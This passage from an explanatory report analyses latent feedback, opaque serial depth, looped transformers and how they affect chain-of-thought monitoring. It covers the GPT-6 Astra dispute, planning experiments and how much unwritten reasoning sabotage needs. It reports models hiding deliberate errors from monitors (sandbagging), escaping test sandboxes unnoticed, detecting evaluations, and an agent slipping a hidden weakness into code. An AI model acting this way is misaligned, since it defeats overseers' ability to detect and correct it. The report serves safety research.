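These savings assume a fixed model size. Huang and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a developer used the extra computation for an ordinary transformer about 1.2 times as large. In every case they used to fit their formula, the larger model predicted text slightly better than the smaller one with latent feedback. The larger model would cost more to run, however, so a developer who wants low running costs still has a reason to widen the channel.

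Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) widened this channel further in a paper dated 3 December. They first tested which layer's output is most useful to send back. In both models they tried, a layer somewhat below the last did best. In their design, Attention Latent Feedback, the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer can each read a weighted mixture of the previous token's outputs from the same level and above. The first layer also receives the last layer's state.

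This design improved on the full-bandwidth transformer at all three sizes tested. Its gain over an ordinary model of 1.6 billion parameters was equivalent to training that model on 1.38 times as many tokens. At 4 billion parameters, average accuracy on 17 tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%. Generating a token took about 1.1% more computation. A simpler version that read only the same level and the next three kept 89% to 94% of the improvement in prediction, so most of the benefit came from nearby levels.

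A model with Gemma 3 1B's dimensions has 26 layers with two parts each, and each part would receive a mixture as large as a hidden state, which is 18,432 bits. The total would be 52 × 18,432 = 958,464 bits per token, which is 52 times the size of a single hidden state and more than 53,000 times the size of the written token.

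## Opaque serial depth as a measure of unwritten reasoning

Latent feedback widens the channel between tokens and lets a model carry out much longer chains of steps without writing anything down. Counting bits does not show how long those chains can be. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a separate measure of this length, called opaque serial depth. It is the largest number of operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a system can perform between two points that people can read.

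Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the model as a circuit. Counting layers would be simpler, but it is often unclear what counts as a layer. Each gate in the circuit either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so a network's depth is that of the shallowest one whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without the size limit, a shallow circuit could replace a very long computation with an enormous table of every possible input and its answer.

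To calculate opaque serial depth, someone first has to decide which points are interpretable. In an ordinary language model, these are the prompt and the written tokens. The algorithm starts at each interpretable point and follows every path back towards the inputs until it reaches another interpretable point, adding up the depth of the operations along the way. The opaque serial depth is the largest total for any path. Most operations have a depth of one, but adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because each gate adds only two numbers.

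Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive or 0 otherwise. Each unit in the first hidden layer has only one input, so it needs one level to multiply and one to replace a negative result with 0. Each unit in the second has four inputs, so it also needs two levels to add the products in pairs, for a total of four. The output needs one level to multiply and two to add. The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

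### Depth of real models

At the maximum input length of 32,768 tokens, the same method gives 169 levels for each short-range layer of Gemma 3 1B and 181 for each layer that covers the whole input. The 22 short-range and four whole-input layers add up to 4,442 levels. Looking up the token at the start and scoring the vocabulary at the end add 48, for a total of 4,490.

| Model | Layers | Depth, calculated by hand | Depth, calculated by software |
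|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The software analyzes a model's code in seconds, but it misses some shortcuts, so its results are about 28% higher. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the weights. That model had a depth of 4,096 levels, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they conclude that such models are probably shallower. But much of this difference comes from the number of layers, since the mixture-of-experts model has 28 and Gemma has 48.

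For a transformer with L layers, a hidden state of D numbers and a text of T tokens, depth is proportional to L(log T + log D). Doubling the text length adds only eight levels in Gemma 3 1B. For a recurrent network, which updates a state at each token, depth is proportional to (L + T) log D, because a chain can move up through the layers and along the text. If a model reasons in hidden states for S steps, as in *Coconut*, its depth is proportional to S × L(log T + log D). A memory that stores hidden states for later conversations removes the limit, because each conversation can add to the chain.

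State-space models are an exception among recurrent designs. As the earlier example with 6h + 7 showed, a single rule can describe the combined effect of two tokens on the state. A circuit can therefore combine the tokens in pairs, as it does when adding numbers, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Redwood Research therefore counts only a moderate increase for Mamba, a state-space model, even though Mamba normally processes text one token at a time.

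### Redwood Research's version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely partly on judgement to decide which points are interpretable, while Redwood Research sets stricter rules. A point where the model outputs tokens breaks the chain only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code. All the tokens it can output must get their meaning from that training, except for a few with a defined function, such as marking the end of a text. Developers must not have changed the model to use the tokens as a code for something else, such as its own hidden states. Training also must not adjust the tokens through small continuous changes, as it does hidden states.

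These rules exclude a model that reasons in newly invented tokens. They also exclude a model that feeds itself a mixture of several tokens at once, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still treat such a mixture as interpretable. But they allow ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, even if this training garbles the written reasoning. A developer can apply these rules before training, but as a result, a model can have low opaque serial depth even if nobody can understand what it writes.

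Redwood Research uses a more permissive definition of the circuit, which allows up to 10²⁶ gates, each computing any function that turns two 32-bit values into one. One gate can therefore multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the products and set a negative result to 0, which takes three levels under the other definition. Two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers also fit into one 32-bit value, so a gate at the start of a sum can combine four of them. With these savings, and with some operations running in parallel, the 22 short-range layers of Gemma 3 1B take 73 levels each, the 4 whole-input layers take 79 each, and choosing the token takes 32, for a total of 1,954 levels.

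This is the same model that had a depth of 4,490, so figures from the two versions are not comparable. The difference is even clearer for the small network, which takes one number and outputs one number. Under Redwood Research's rules, a single gate can replace the whole network, so its depth falls from nine to one.

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research estimates the depth as the number of layers times (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17), with the logarithms rounded up. This gives 1,976 for Gemma 3 1B, close to the detailed count. No open model that writes out its reasoning has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

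Depth has also grown slowly. In open models, it has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so a model needs 16 times as many to become twice as deep. If developers expand training data in proportion to those parameters, depth grows as the eighth root of training computation. If training computation keeps growing at its historical rate of five times a year, depth would rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

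DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an outlier because each of its 61 layers has two operations that repeatedly rescale a small table of numbers. Each operation adds about 100 levels to the model's longest path, for a total of about 12,200. Without these operations, the path would be 25% shorter. Each one works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could not carry out any dangerous reasoning. Redwood Research calls the result a flaw in its definition of opaque serial depth.

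Larger gates would remove this problem. Sixteen 32-bit numbers fit into two 256-bit values, so one gate with inputs of that size could do all the rescaling at once. But one such gate could also compute a small trained part of a network, and the definition would need further changes to prevent that. Kimi K3, another open model, has a high depth because it uses a form of linear attention. Redwood Research finds this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from ordinary layers.

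### How depth differs from bandwidth

Wang and colleagues state that latent feedback adds no asymptotic depth when a model generates text. With or without it, each token takes one pass through L layers, so generating T tokens takes about T × L layers in sequence. But latent feedback greatly increases depth under Redwood Research's measure.

Both statements are correct. In an ordinary transformer, the long chain of computation passes through the written tokens. Wang and colleagues count the whole chain, while Redwood Research treats every written token as a break and counts only the stretch between breaks. Latent feedback adds a second chain that runs through hidden states alongside the text, unbroken by readable tokens. If a model like Gemma 3 1B generates 1,000 tokens, the whole chain has nearly two million levels with or without latent feedback. The longest unreadable stretch has 1,954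 levels without it and nearly two million with it.

A few changes to Gemma 3 1B show how depth and bandwidth can vary separately. The depths in this table follow Redwood Research's rules.

| Design | Bits returned to the first layer at the next token | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 | 1,954 |
| All layers run twice for each token | 18 | about 3,900 |
| 1,000 steps of reasoning in invented tokens | about 18 | nearly 2 million |
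| 1,000 steps with latent feedback | 18,450 | nearly 2 million |

A cap of 18 bits on this channel would allow the first three designs, although the third is about 1,000 times as deep as the first. A depth limit of 5,000 would rule out the last two but would hardly restrict the width of the channels inside a forward pass. Doubling the width of the hidden state doubles the bits each layer can pass to the next but adds only about 100 levels of depth.

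Redwood Research also considered counting a break wherever the model outputs only a few bits, whatever those bits mean. This would be easier to define formally, but it would make the model with invented tokens appear as shallow as one that reasons in English. A very narrow channel may also lead a model to pack hidden meanings into its few tokens, though Redwood Research is unsure how much weight to give this argument.

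Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. If many agents with latent feedback start sending each other hidden states instead of text, the longest chain may hardly change, but the amount of computation that people can't read multiplies. Redwood Research suggests separately tracking the total number of operations in such a group.

### The missing lower bound

The depth figures above are upper bounds. A circuit of the stated depth can do what the model does, and a shallower one may exist. An upper bound is useful for a safety argument because it shows that the model cannot need a longer chain than the figure states. The bound holds for every setting of the weights. But a capability ceiling also requires a proven minimum depth for the dangerous task.

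If someone proved that a planning problem written in 32,768 tokens needs at least 3,000 levels under Redwood Research's rules, then Gemma 3 1B, which has 1,954 levels, could not solve every case of it in a single forward pass. No such proof exists. The easy argument, that an answer depending on the whole input needs enough levels to combine all of it, proves a minimum of only 15 levels. At 18 bits per token, Gemma's longest input fills 18,432 values of 32 bits, which can be combined in pairs in 15 levels.

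Proving much stronger depth bounds would require a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Theorists still appear to have no proof that any efficiently solvable problem lies outside NC1, the class of problems whose circuits need only a fixed multiple of log n levels. The pointer-chasing bounds don't depend on any conjecture, but a depth bound has to rule out every way of doing the computation itself in fewer steps.

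Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore rely on unproven conjectures when they argue that limited depth would restrict planning. They cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about Markov decision processes, in which a planner chooses a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. If widely believed conjectures hold, no circuits of low depth and reasonable size can solve this planning problem in general. The result is asymptotic, so even a proof of the conjectures would not show how much depth is needed to produce a plan of a given length.

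The limit also applies only between readable tokens, so at best, low opaque serial depth means that a model has to write down intermediate results to do a task, not that it can't do the task. Redwood Research presents its measure as a proxy for how much reasoning a model can hide, not as a guarantee. It expects that many serious threats, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside the company, take a lot of step-by-step reasoning, but accepts that some harmful acts do not.

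A high opaque serial depth doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either. Wang and colleagues' models could in principle run unwritten chains of reasoning hundreds of forward passes long, but the researchers' test with reconstructed caches suggests that the models made little use of this ability.

### Looped transformers

A developer can also deepen a model by running the same layers several times before it produces a token. This design is called a looped transformer, or recurrent depth. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which passes each token through all 22 of its layers twice. The model is therefore as deep as one with 44 layers and does as much computation, but it stores the weights of only 22.

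ByteDance's Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, so each token passes through 192 layers. An experimental model from 2025 has two layers at the start, two at the end and a group of four in the middle that repeats. Its developers varied the number of loops during training, so users can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops when they run it. With 64 loops, each token passes through 260 layers. Performance on some tests improved little beyond about eight loops, but mathematics and programming benefited from more.

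One reason to use loops is to reduce training computation. Raschka describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and cache size. The study estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

Running the whole model k times per token, or looping it, makes it about k times as deep under either definition of opaque serial depth. Two loops through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120. The main difference is that loops are easier to add. Unlike latent feedback, looping does not carry a hidden state from the last layer at one token to the first layer at the next, so the written token remains the only return path and its bandwidth stays the same.

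### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which it released two days later. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's response that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The concern was that Astra could do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

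Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying its technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. As Raschka explains, a looped transformer can still write out a chain of thought, and the loops add computation before each token of it. Kahn is therefore wrong to write that the model's only readable output is its final answer.

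Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report losses of monitorability.

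The reply did not settle whether Astra uses loops. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny it and that OpenAI gave no further details when asked. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique, which would imply that Astra does use it. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops, but considers this unconfirmed because a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's description.

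Pachocki's figure is reassuring about the most extreme possibility, because a model that reasoned in hidden states for 1,000 steps would be about 1,000 times as deep as a single forward pass, not twice as deep. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, and Pachocki does not explain in his statement how the company measures depth. GPT-4 is also from 2023, and at the growth rate Redwood Research calculates, depth would have doubled since then without any loops. Most open models, however, have hardly become deeper, and Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

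OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it writes shorter chains of thought, and sometimes none. In two of the test settings, Astra remained harder to monitor even when the two models' chains were equally long.

Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems and told them what form their reasoning should take, such as alternating between upper- and lower-case letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. In another test, OpenAI told the models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

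However, Astra could not hide long reasoning. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve a mathematics problem while it worked on a programming task. The problems all took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected the secret work. This suggests that Astra still depends on written tokens for long computations, as expected of a model with limited depth. But OpenAI chose the problems because Astra needs written reasoning to solve them, so the test does not show which dangerous tasks need it.

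Redwood Research considers the cause of the decline in monitorability unclear, but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, which increased especially during reinforcement learning. That statement does not cover Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning, although OpenAI found that this ability is correlated with control. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol.

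Raschka thinks that more capable models need less written reasoning because they make fewer mistakes. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens for similar results, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. Fewer mistakes could explain why Astra's chains are shorter, but not why Astra has so much more control over chains of the same length. Separating the effects of training and depth would require comparing models that differ in only one of them.

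Even an exact depth for Astra would apply only to the number of loops in use when OpenAI measured it. If a model can run with more loops than its developer normally allows, a setting limits its depth, and someone can change it after the safety assessment. A depth limit meant to support a guarantee must therefore cover the largest number of loops the system can run.

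## Does multi-step planning need high bandwidth?

A bandwidth cap can limit planning only if planning takes more bits than the cap allows, as the second premise requires. A finished plan takes very few bits. With eight possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ possible plans, so 60 bits can specify any of them. Four of Gemma's 18-bit tokens can carry one such plan, and a single 18,432-bit hidden state could carry 307.

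Finding the plan is the only step that could need high bandwidth, and only if the necessary facts are split between components. A component that has all the facts can plan alone, however difficult the planning is, because communication complexity does not count computation. Even if the facts are split, a bandwidth cap the size of one hidden state cannot rule out any plan whose facts fit into 1,024 tokens, because one component can send the other all its text.

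Whether a tighter bandwidth cap could rule out multi-step planning depends on the kind of planning. Theorists have studied three kinds: following a chain of lookups, finding a path through a graph, and choosing actions whose results are uncertain.

### Chains and paths

Following a chain of lookups is pointer chasing, which needs many rounds but little bandwidth. With tables of about a million entries, 20 steps take only 400 bits if the components can exchange 20 messages. But following a chain only shows where a given series of actions leads, and a planner also has to choose among many series.

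Finding a path through a graph includes that choice. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a source. The planner is given the end of one branch as its target and has to name the first point on the way there.

A small star graph shows how to count the bits two components exchange when each knows only some of the links. The graph has three branches, and each runs from the source through an A point and a B point to a C point. One component, Alice, knows the target, the links from the source to the A points, and the links between the B and C points. The other, Bob, knows only the links between the A and B points, which are A1–B2, A2–B3 and A3–B1.

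The target is C1, and Alice sees that it connects to B3. She sends "B3", which takes two bits because there are three B points. Bob sees that B3 connects to A2 and sends "A2" back in two more bits. They have found the right first step with four bits.

If Bob can send only one message and has to send it first, he doesn't know which of his links matters. There are six ways to pair three A points with three B points, but a two-bit message has only four possible values, so at least two pairings would share a message and Alice would choose the wrong branch for some target. Bob needs three bits, which is still fewer than the four bits used when both send a message. But the number of pairings grows very quickly with the number of branches. For 1,000 branches, the exchange of two messages takes 20 bits, while a single message from Bob takes 8,530.

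Longer branches require little extra communication if Alice and Bob can keep exchanging messages. If there are 1,000 branches of 20 links each, and the links alternate between Alice and Bob, they need 19 messages of ten bits, or 190 bits in total.

Searching a star graph takes little communication because only one path leads back from the target. Other graphs can require much more communication for a much shorter plan. Suppose an intruder wants to reach a database through one of 1,000 user accounts. Alice knows which accounts the intruder can get into, and Bob knows which accounts can open the database. Naming a suitable account takes ten bits, but finding out whether one exists is the set disjointness problem. Any method that never errs therefore needs at least 1,000 bits in the worst case, and randomness reduces this by no more than a constant factor.

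The length of a plan is therefore a poor guide to the bandwidth it needs. Finding the two-step plan for reaching the database can take five times as many bits as finding a 20-step path through the star graph. The bandwidth depends on how many possibilities each side would have to tell the other about. If the intruder can get into only ten accounts, Alice can name them all in 100 bits.

The communication needed also has an upper limit for graphs of any shape. Alice names every point that her links reach from the start, Bob adds every new point that his links reach from those, and they continue until neither can add any more. They name each point at most once, so a graph of 1,000 points takes at most about 10,000 bits, even if it has hundreds of thousands of links. That is still less than one hidden state, but it would take about 560 tokens at 18 bits per token, so a cap at the width of a token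 would also need a limit on the number of tokens.

### Planning when results are uncertain

In a Markov decision process, an action can have several possible results. The planner has a list of situations, called states. For each state and action, it knows the immediate reward and the probability of each next state. To find the actions with the highest average total reward, it can work backwards from the end with this formula:

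Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₜ₋₁(s′) ]

Vₜ(s) is the highest average reward the planner can get from state s with t steps left. To compute it, the planner takes each action a, adds the immediate reward r to the average value of the next state s′ under the probabilities P, and keeps the largest sum. Suppose one action gives a reward of 2 and always leads to a state worth 3, for a total of 5. Another gives no reward but has a 70% chance of leading to a state worth 10 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth 0, for an average of 7. The second action is better, so the current state is worth 7.

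Each stage of this calculation uses the values from the stage before. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem is P-complete, which means a simple, highly parallel procedure can translate any problem solvable in polynomial time into this one. If low-depth circuits could solve it, they could solve all of those problems too, which most theorists believe is impossible.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that low-depth circuits are enough for planning if each action has only one possible result. A circuit can find the best two-step route between every pair of states by trying every state in between, then combine those routes into the best four-step routes, then eight-step routes, and so on. A transformer can use the same doubling for chains of lookups. So a plan with many steps doesn't always need a long chain of computation, even in theory.

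P-completeness is also evidence about depth and doesn't imply a minimum bandwidth. For example, a process with 100 states and eight actions in each has 800 state-action pairs. If each pair has two possible next states, naming them takes 14 bits, and the probability and reward might take eight bits each. The complete description is then 800 × 30 = 24,000 bits. If Alice and Bob each have half, Alice can send her 12,000 bits in a single hidden state, and Bob can do all the planning himself.

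Real planning problems rarely come with a complete list of states, because even forty yes-or-no facts about a computer network give about a trillion combinations. Having so many states makes the best plan even harder to find, but an attacker only needs a plan that works in the case at hand. A theorem about finding the best plan in every case does not rule out finding such a plan.

### How many steps models can plan in one forward pass

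Xu and colleagues used star graphs to test how far language models can plan before they write anything. Each graph had two to ten branches of m randomly numbered points, and the model saw the links in random order. All branches look alike near the source, so a model can beat random guessing only by tracing the links between the source and the target. Training rewarded only the correct first point, and all the graphs in a training run had the same branch length, so the models could not practise on shorter branches first.

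The researchers counted a model as able to plan m steps if it did clearly better than guessing for at least one of the branch counts they tried.

| Model | Preparation | Most steps planned |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
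| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer had eight layers, and versions with 16 and 32 layers did no better. Larger models handled more branches but not many more steps. OpenAI does not let outsiders fine-tune GPT-5.4, so that model's result may understate what training could achieve.

These limits come from learning, not from the architecture. Models that learned on five-step graphs could also solve some graphs with up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers, trained on short and long searches together, learned to plan at least 15 steps in one forward pass. Weights for longer planning therefore exist even though training on final answers alone did not produce them, so a capability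 ceiling has to hold for those weights too.

A lack of bandwidth can't explain the failures either. Even after fine-tuning, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o failed on graphs with two branches of six points. Such a graph has 13 points and 12 links, so naming both ends of each link at four bits per name takes 96 bits. A hidden state the size of Gemma 3 1B's could hold 192 copies of the graph. The models that failed on longer branches often seemed to run out of steps instead. In 95% of its errors, the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B found the right branch but named a point partway along it.

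Xu and colleagues taught models to write down each step from the target back to the source, and the models could solve 20-step graphs after 20 training updates. Written tokens carry much less information than hidden states, but they let the model use all its layers again at every step. On this task, the extra steps helped far more than extra bandwidth could have.

Xu and colleagues see this as support for monitoring the chain of thought, because a model that cannot plan far in its hidden states has to write out longer plans. They thought the limit was unlikely to disappear suddenly in the strongest models. They published in April 2026, five months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

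### Longer tasks without written reasoning

*Think Fast*, a study from June 2026, measured the same ability on a wide range of tasks. It estimated each model's time horizon without written reasoning, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, with an uncertainty range of 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

When researchers later gave Astra 37 of the study's benchmarks, it scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the tests were too easy to show the limits of its ability. The usual calculation gave an estimate of two and a half hours, with an uncertainty range that had no upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. When they instead left out the ten easiest benchmarks, the estimate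 was nine minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, but this depends heavily on the imaginary failures, and Astra might well solve some tasks that take people two hours.

The results for individual benchmarks are more useful for judging planning. One benchmark is a chain of up to ten lookups, which is close to pointer chasing. GPT-5.5 answered 63% of these questions correctly and Astra answered all of them. But Astra did much worse on puzzles that require searching through possible moves. Its estimated horizon was 24 minutes for competition mathematics, about 70 seconds for chess puzzles and 17 seconds for the Tower of London, a standard planning puzzle about moving coloured balls between pegs. So a long horizon in mathematics doesn't imply an equally long one in planning.

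Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The filler is the same for every problem, so its written tokens carry no information about the solution. Any useful intermediate results must have passed through the cache, which a cap on written tokens would not restrict.

Most of these benchmarks mix knowledge, parallel work and step-by-step work. LatentMathBench, which appeared in September 2026, is meant to isolate step-by-step work. The prompt assigns small starting values to four variables, then gives a long list of instructions such as b = b − d or a = b // 3, where // means division rounded down to a whole number. The model has to give the final value of one variable immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The longest calculations that Astra got right half the time were about four times as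 long as those for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as those for GPT-4.

The benchmark's author later found that Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing all the steps. Division makes this easier because it discards information. For example, 7 // 3 and 8 // 3 are both 2, so an error in an earlier step may not affect the answer. The author therefore made versions of the benchmark that use only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation, all of which can produce any value. Every model did worse on these, but Astra could still do calculations about three times as long as the other models could.

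LatentMathBench needs very little bandwidth. If each variable fits into 16 bits, everything a component must pass on halfway through the list fits into 64 bits, or four tokens. A cap of 64 bits per step would therefore not prevent the calculation, whether it has ten instructions or a thousand. The calculation is hard because it takes many steps, and the Astra result shows how much the number of steps a model can do can differ between models whose depths, according to OpenAI, are within a factor of two of each other.

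Models have improved similarly on general-knowledge questions. On the forum LessWrong, Subramani describes 24 questions that need several facts in succession. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered them at least 20 times without reasoning tokens. In one question, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport honours, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was always right, and Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only by its position on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When the model first had to identify the Danube from Einstein's birthplace, Astra was right 20% of the time.

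Subramani concludes that Astra can manage four or five such steps if some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Subramani suspects that looping helps because it gives the model several chances to look up facts stored in its early layers. This would add depth without widening the written channel.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in tests before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网, Astra solved mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing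 out its working. The best earlier model could solve problems that take them about six minutes.

These minutes measure how hard a problem is for people, not how many steps a model needs. They can also be rough. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, an earlier measurement of the same kind, ryan_greenblatt (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical competitor.

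Models' ability to reason without writing out their steps may keep growing even if no one widens a channel. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that this ability improves when initial training makes models better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also improve it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link between prediction and this kind of reasoning. A developer who keeps a design's bandwidth fixed therefore cannot assume that later models of that design will plan no further than the first one.

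### How much thought does sabotage take?

Limits on unwritten planning would prevent serious harm only if the harm requires more planning than the limits allow. Korbak and colleagues rely on the idea that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks", and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth to make that idea precise. If secretly taking over a computer system is a hard task in this sense, a model would have to write down at least part of its plan, where a monitor could read it.

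The experiments give this argument some support. A model that manages about 17 seconds' worth of a coloured-ball puzzle is unlikely to work out a long and unfamiliar attack in one forward pass. Subramani guesses that a model would need many steps of reasoning to copy its own weights out of the company or take power from people, but admits to not knowing how to do these things and gives no specific number.

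Subramani guesses, however, that simple sandbagging takes zero to three steps, which even Sol could manage. A model only has to recognise that it is being tested and give a wrong answer. Sandbagging that goes undetected in a determined search would take more steps, because the errors would have to look natural and stay consistent across many questions.

The institute's tests with simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can access and do, show the same difference between simple and complicated actions. Researchers told models to escape while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, as 凤凰网 reports. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the researchers had switched off its safeguards. The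 monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, but a real attacker would choose the simplest route that works.

An agent can also carry out a long attack without a long plan, by choosing one action, seeing what happens and then choosing the next. With eight options per step, comparing every 20-step plan means comparing 2⁶⁰ possibilities, but choosing the most promising option 20 times means looking at only 160. Choosing step by step works well when the agent can reliably tell which options are promising, as it might if its training data described many similar attacks, but it works badly in a maze full of dead ends. The solution to a Markov decision process is similarly a rule that gives the best action for each state, and a model that has learned such a rule can follow it without planning.

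Much of the planning may also be harmless. An agent repairing a company's software will work out in writing which files matter, who can change them and when the tests run. If it wanted to insert a hidden weakness, it could use all of that reasoning and add only one unwritten decision about a single line of code. The sabotage might depend on a long chain of reasoning, but the part a monitor needs to see could be only a few steps long.

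For this reason, ryan_greenblatt treats the ability to reason without writing as a key risk factor for scheming, even though the measurements use easy mathematics problems. This ability makes more kinds of harm possible without a written trace, but it doesn't determine how much reasoning a given harm requires. Nobody has measured that amount for any serious act of sabotage, and it probably differs greatly between a well-defended system and one with an obvious weakness.

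Even a proof that sabotage always takes long serial thought would not show that a bandwidth cap prevents it, because the components could do that thinking with a few bits per step, as in LatentMathBench, or one component could do it alone. The designer would have to divide the facts so that no component could plan the attack by itself, and limit the total number of bits the components exchange. In the database example, no method could find a usable account in every case under a 500-bit limit, but an intruder with access to only ten accounts could list them in 100 bits.

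## Does working out one's situation need high bandwidth?

Safety tests lose much of their value if a model can tell when someone is testing it. A single sentence may reveal the test, or the evidence may be scattered across a long text or several components. The second premise holds for this ability only if combining the evidence takes more bits than the cap allows.

Whether the system is in a test or in real use is a one-bit conclusion. Any cap that lets components work together at all lets that bit through, so once one component has reached the conclusion, it can pass it to the others. A useful conclusion may be slightly longer, because it may need to include what the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their results, but telling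 them its purpose, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially. Even so, identifying one purpose among 1,000 takes only ten bits. A cap can therefore affect only how a system reaches the conclusion, which depends on how the clues are spread out.

### Clues that add up

Suppose each component sees a different clue and the clues are independent, meaning that within tests, and within real conversations, the presence of one clue doesn't change the probability of another. The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, which is its frequency in tests divided by its frequency in real conversations. A clue that occurs in 30% of tests and 10% of real conversations has a ratio of 3. If two other components have clues with ratios of 2 and ½, the combined ratio is 3 × 2 × ½ = 3, so the odds that the conversation is a test are three times what they were before the clues were seen.

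Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each component only has to send one number. *On the Price of Decentralization in Decentralized Detection* (2024) gives the best rule for a party with all the evidence, which is to compare the sum with the logarithm of the initial odds against the situation being a test.

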